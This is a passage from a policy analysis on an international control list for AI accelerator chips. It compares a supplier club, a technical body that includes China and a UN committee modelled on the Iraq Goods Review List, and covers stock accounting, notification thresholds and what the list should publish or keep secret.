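The parties could reduce the problem by separating measurement from policy. Governments would agree by consensus on a threshold, such as a TPP of 4,800, and the engineers would decide by majority vote whether a particular product met it. Suppose a manufacturer declares a TPP of 4,700 for a new chip and another party believes the true figure is 4,900. A laboratory in a third country could settle the dispute within weeks by testing a sample. A proposal to lower the threshold to 2,400 would go to the governments,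 because testing can't determine what the threshold should be.

A consensus rule would still make the threshold hard to change. The parties could agree on a schedule of future thresholds when they signed the agreement, before anyone knew whose products they would cover. They might be reluctant to do this without knowing how the technology would develop, but otherwise they would have to negotiate each change after a company had billions of dollars at stake.

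Taiwan's status would be another difficulty. Taiwan belongs to neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China would resist any arrangement that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization dealt with this by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". Something similar might work for a technical body, which would need TSMC's production records more than it needed Taiwan to be represented as a state.

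### A UN committee

The UN Security Council wrote a list of this kind for Iraq. The oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend the money on civilian goods while under sanctions. Before May 2002, a sanctions committee reviewed the contracts, and any Council member could delay one indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002). The Council then adopted a Goods Review List of about 300 pages. The American government text *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* explains that goods with possible military uses still went to the committee if they were on the list, while unlisted goods needed only a review by UN officials.

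The exporting state or a UN agency sent each application to a UN office, which had ten working days to review and register it. Experts from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, then compared the goods with the list. The office, the IAEA and UNMOVIC could also recommend changes to the list if it proved to be obstructing humanitarian supplies. The sanctions committee could recommend additions and deletions, but only the Council could adopt them.

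The Security Council could change the list quickly. On 4 December 2002, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1447 (2002)* (2002) gave the Council 30 days to adjust it. The Council adopted the changes on 30 December in *Resolution 1454 (2002)* (2002), and they took effect one minute after midnight. They covered items as different as carbon nanotubes, fast workboats and tyres for heavy lorries. The Council also required reviews after 90 days and before the end of a 180-day period that had begun on 5 December.

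In 2002, the UN Security Council voted 13 to none to adjust its list of restricted goods for Iraq, with Russia and Syria abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Adjusts List of Restricted Goods, Procedures of Iraq 'Oil-for-Food' Programme* (2002), Syria complained that the negotiations had left too little time to examine such a technical list. Russia objected that the list restricted purely civilian goods and that blocked requests for lorries were already harming the distribution of aid. Either complaint could come up again over AI hardware, especially switches that telephone companies also buy. The list lasted only about a year, because the Council lifted most trade sanctions on Iraq after the invasion of 2003.

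Some entries applied only above a certain quantity. Antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin, which treats anthrax, needed committee review only if an order exceeded Iraq's normal consumption. The Secretary-General had 60 days to work out that level. A similar rule might suit ordinary networking gear, since a few fast switches are little cause for concern, but an order far larger than the buyer's declared data centre requires would be worth investigating.

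A UN list could bind every member state, including transit states that would never join a supplier club. However, any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Russia abstained in 2002 because it disliked the text but did not consider it worth a veto. A permanent member seems unlikely to do the same for a list of its own accelerators. The UN also controlled the account that paid Iraq's suppliers, which gave the suppliers a good reason to fill in the forms. Suppliers of AI hardware would not have that incentive, because their buyers pay them directly.

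| | Supplier club | Technical body including China | UN committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes items | Any member | The body's engineers or any party | Committee members and technical agencies |
| Who can block them | Formally nobody, but a main producer can leave out its own product | Any party for a new threshold, no single party for a product that meets it | Any permanent member of the Security Council, by veto |
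| How members settle disputes | Talks, or different national lists | Laboratory tests for facts, negotiation for policy | A Council vote |
| Likely speed of change | Weeks or months | Weeks for a product, possibly years for a threshold | A month under a deadline, otherwise open-ended |
| Reach | Members' exports | Members' production, stocks and trade | Trade by all UN members |

The technical body is the only one of the three that could realistically cover hardware inside both the United States and China, but it would take the longest to set up. A supplier club could write the first version in the meantime, provided it used technical thresholds that China could later accept for its own chips.

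### Covering members' own hardware

The four CHPL partners do not count the microchips in their own factories, because the list exists to keep goods away from Russia. An AI agreement would require its members to limit themselves. Customs codes would not help track a Huawei accelerator made in Shanghai and installed in Guizhou, or an American chip that a cloud company moves between its data centres in Virginia, because neither crosses a border. The entry for accelerators would need a technical definition that also applied to factory output, domestic sales and chips already in use.

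The trigger list comes closer to this than the CHPL does. A country that imports an item on the list must accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since 1992 the suppliers have required importing countries without nuclear weapons to accept these safeguards on all their current and future nuclear activities, including those that use no imported equipment. An AI agreement could similarly allow a country to buy listed accelerators only if it declared all its large clusters.

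The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. An AI agreement could not copy this exception, because exempting the United States and China would leave out most of the world's AI computing power.

For each kind of listed item, inspectors would have to keep an account of a member's whole stock:

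Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country starts the year with 2,000,000 accelerators, makes 500,000, imports 100,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 40,000. It should have 2,510,000 at the end. If inspectors can account for only 2,490,000, 20,000 are missing. That is less than one per cent of the stock, but it would be enough for 1,250 clusters of 16 if the chips were H100s. A list enforced only at borders would cover the 150,000 chips imported or exported, but not the 500,000 made in the country.

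Existing stocks would be the hardest to account for, because their owners would supply the opening figure. A government could cheat most easily at the start, by leaving some of its chips out of the first declaration. Makers' sales records could expose large omissions of recent Nvidia products. They would be less useful for chips that a state-linked company made and sold domestically, unless inspectors could also see the factory's records.

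The parties would also have to prevent one another from using secrecy laws to withhold trade data. According to the G7 guidance, Russia made some information about its trade in controlled dual-use goods a state secret in 2014. If a party to an AI agreement did the same, its account of its trade would be impossible to check.

### A procedure for updating

The precedents differ in when their members have to look at the list again.

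| List | Scheduled review | How a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| CHPL | None | Each partner publishes its own copy |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Usually updated after the annual meeting | Each member changes its own rules, when it chooses |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Regular, with at least one plenary a year | Each member changes its own rules |
| Goods Review List | After 90 days, before the end of 180 days, then regularly | On the date the Security Council sets |

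The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes agreed changes on its website each year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, according to its *Guidelines*. Some governments may wait for the official version, so a change could take nearly three years to reach a country's law after it was agreed. In that time, Nvidia might replace a listed chip twice. An AI agreement should fix one date on which a change takes effect for all parties.

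A review every six months would be reasonable for AI hardware, and the body should have to publish the outcome even if the list stays the same. When the CHPL doesn't change, outsiders cannot tell whether the partners reviewed it and found nothing to change or have stopped reviewing it.

New chips also need their own trigger. According to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025), the United States took a year to tighten its first thresholds, and in the meantime China could buy slightly weaker chips that BIS said provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Chips above a technical threshold are on the list automatically, so the trigger would have to cover those just below it. The agreement could require makers to notify the body 60 days before they first sold any chip that scored at least 80 per cent of a threshold. Nvidia's H20, at 99 per cent of the lower TPP threshold, would have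 required notice.

An 80 per cent trigger would have missed the A800, whose links ran at two-thirds of the limit, although it trained models nearly as well as the A100. The notification rule should therefore include a second test that compares how quickly a new chip and a listed chip complete a standard training task. This takes more work than reading a datasheet, but only a handful of new chips a year would need it.

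The body should remove an old chip from the list only if the surviving units could no longer make up a forbidden cluster. Export control regimes usually delete an item when it loses its military value or becomes available everywhere, but an old accelerator keeps its computing power however common it becomes. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000, so 51 of them have as much computing power as the 16 H100s at which monitoring would begin in the draft by Scher and his colleagues. Thresholds might have to fall over time, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

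The default when members cannot agree may matter more than the voting rule. If entries expired after three years unless every member renewed them, one government could remove an item by refusing. If entries stayed until every member agreed to remove them, one government could keep an obsolete item on the list and burden its competitors' trade. For accelerators, keeping an unnecessary entry is probably the smaller mistake, because honest owners would lose some time on paperwork, while a premature deletion could release hundreds of thousands of chips from monitoring.

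In an emergency, the head of the technical body could list a product at once for 90 days, and the entry would lapse unless the parties confirmed it. Suppose a maker begins selling 40,000 unlisted chips a month in January. It would have sold 440,000 by an annual meeting in December, but only 40,000 by the time of an emergency listing after one month. A temporary entry could hurt an innocent company, so the maker should be able to ask for a test within, say, two weeks.

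### What to publish and what to keep secret

The CHPL is public because exporters need to see the codes to check for them, but this means smugglers can read it too. The G7 guidance tells exporters to watch for traders who declare a listed item under an unlisted code, and for goods whose code changes between the country of export and the country of arrival. These warnings suggest governments expect smugglers to react to the list, though the guidance gives no figures for how often they do.

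A secret list would be worse than a public one for most purposes. Courts in many countries would not punish a seller for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing. A secret list would also not help small resellers and freight companies, who most need help recognising accelerators. A list shared with dozens of customs services would probably leak, first to people willing to pay for it.

The body could still keep its deliberations private. The Nuclear Suppliers Group holds confidential talks but publishes its lists, along with documents explaining recent changes. Confidentiality before a decision is useful for AI hardware because buyers who hear of a planned restriction can stockpile, as Huawei did with HBM. However, engineers need to consult manufacturers to write a sensible definition, and each company they consult could leak the plan. The best compromise may be to consult a few manufacturers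 under confidentiality rules and have the entry take effect the day it is published.

Inspection methods should stay secret for longer. A smuggler who knows that servers are on the list has to disguise them, but one who also knows that officers open only shipments above a certain weight can split the load. The body should not publish how often it takes random samples, which prices and routes raise suspicion, or which front companies it is watching. It might also have to withhold some of this from the parties' delegations, since a government could be behind the smuggling. That would make the inspectors' work harder to supervise, and the United States and China would each have to trust a staff that included the other's nationals.
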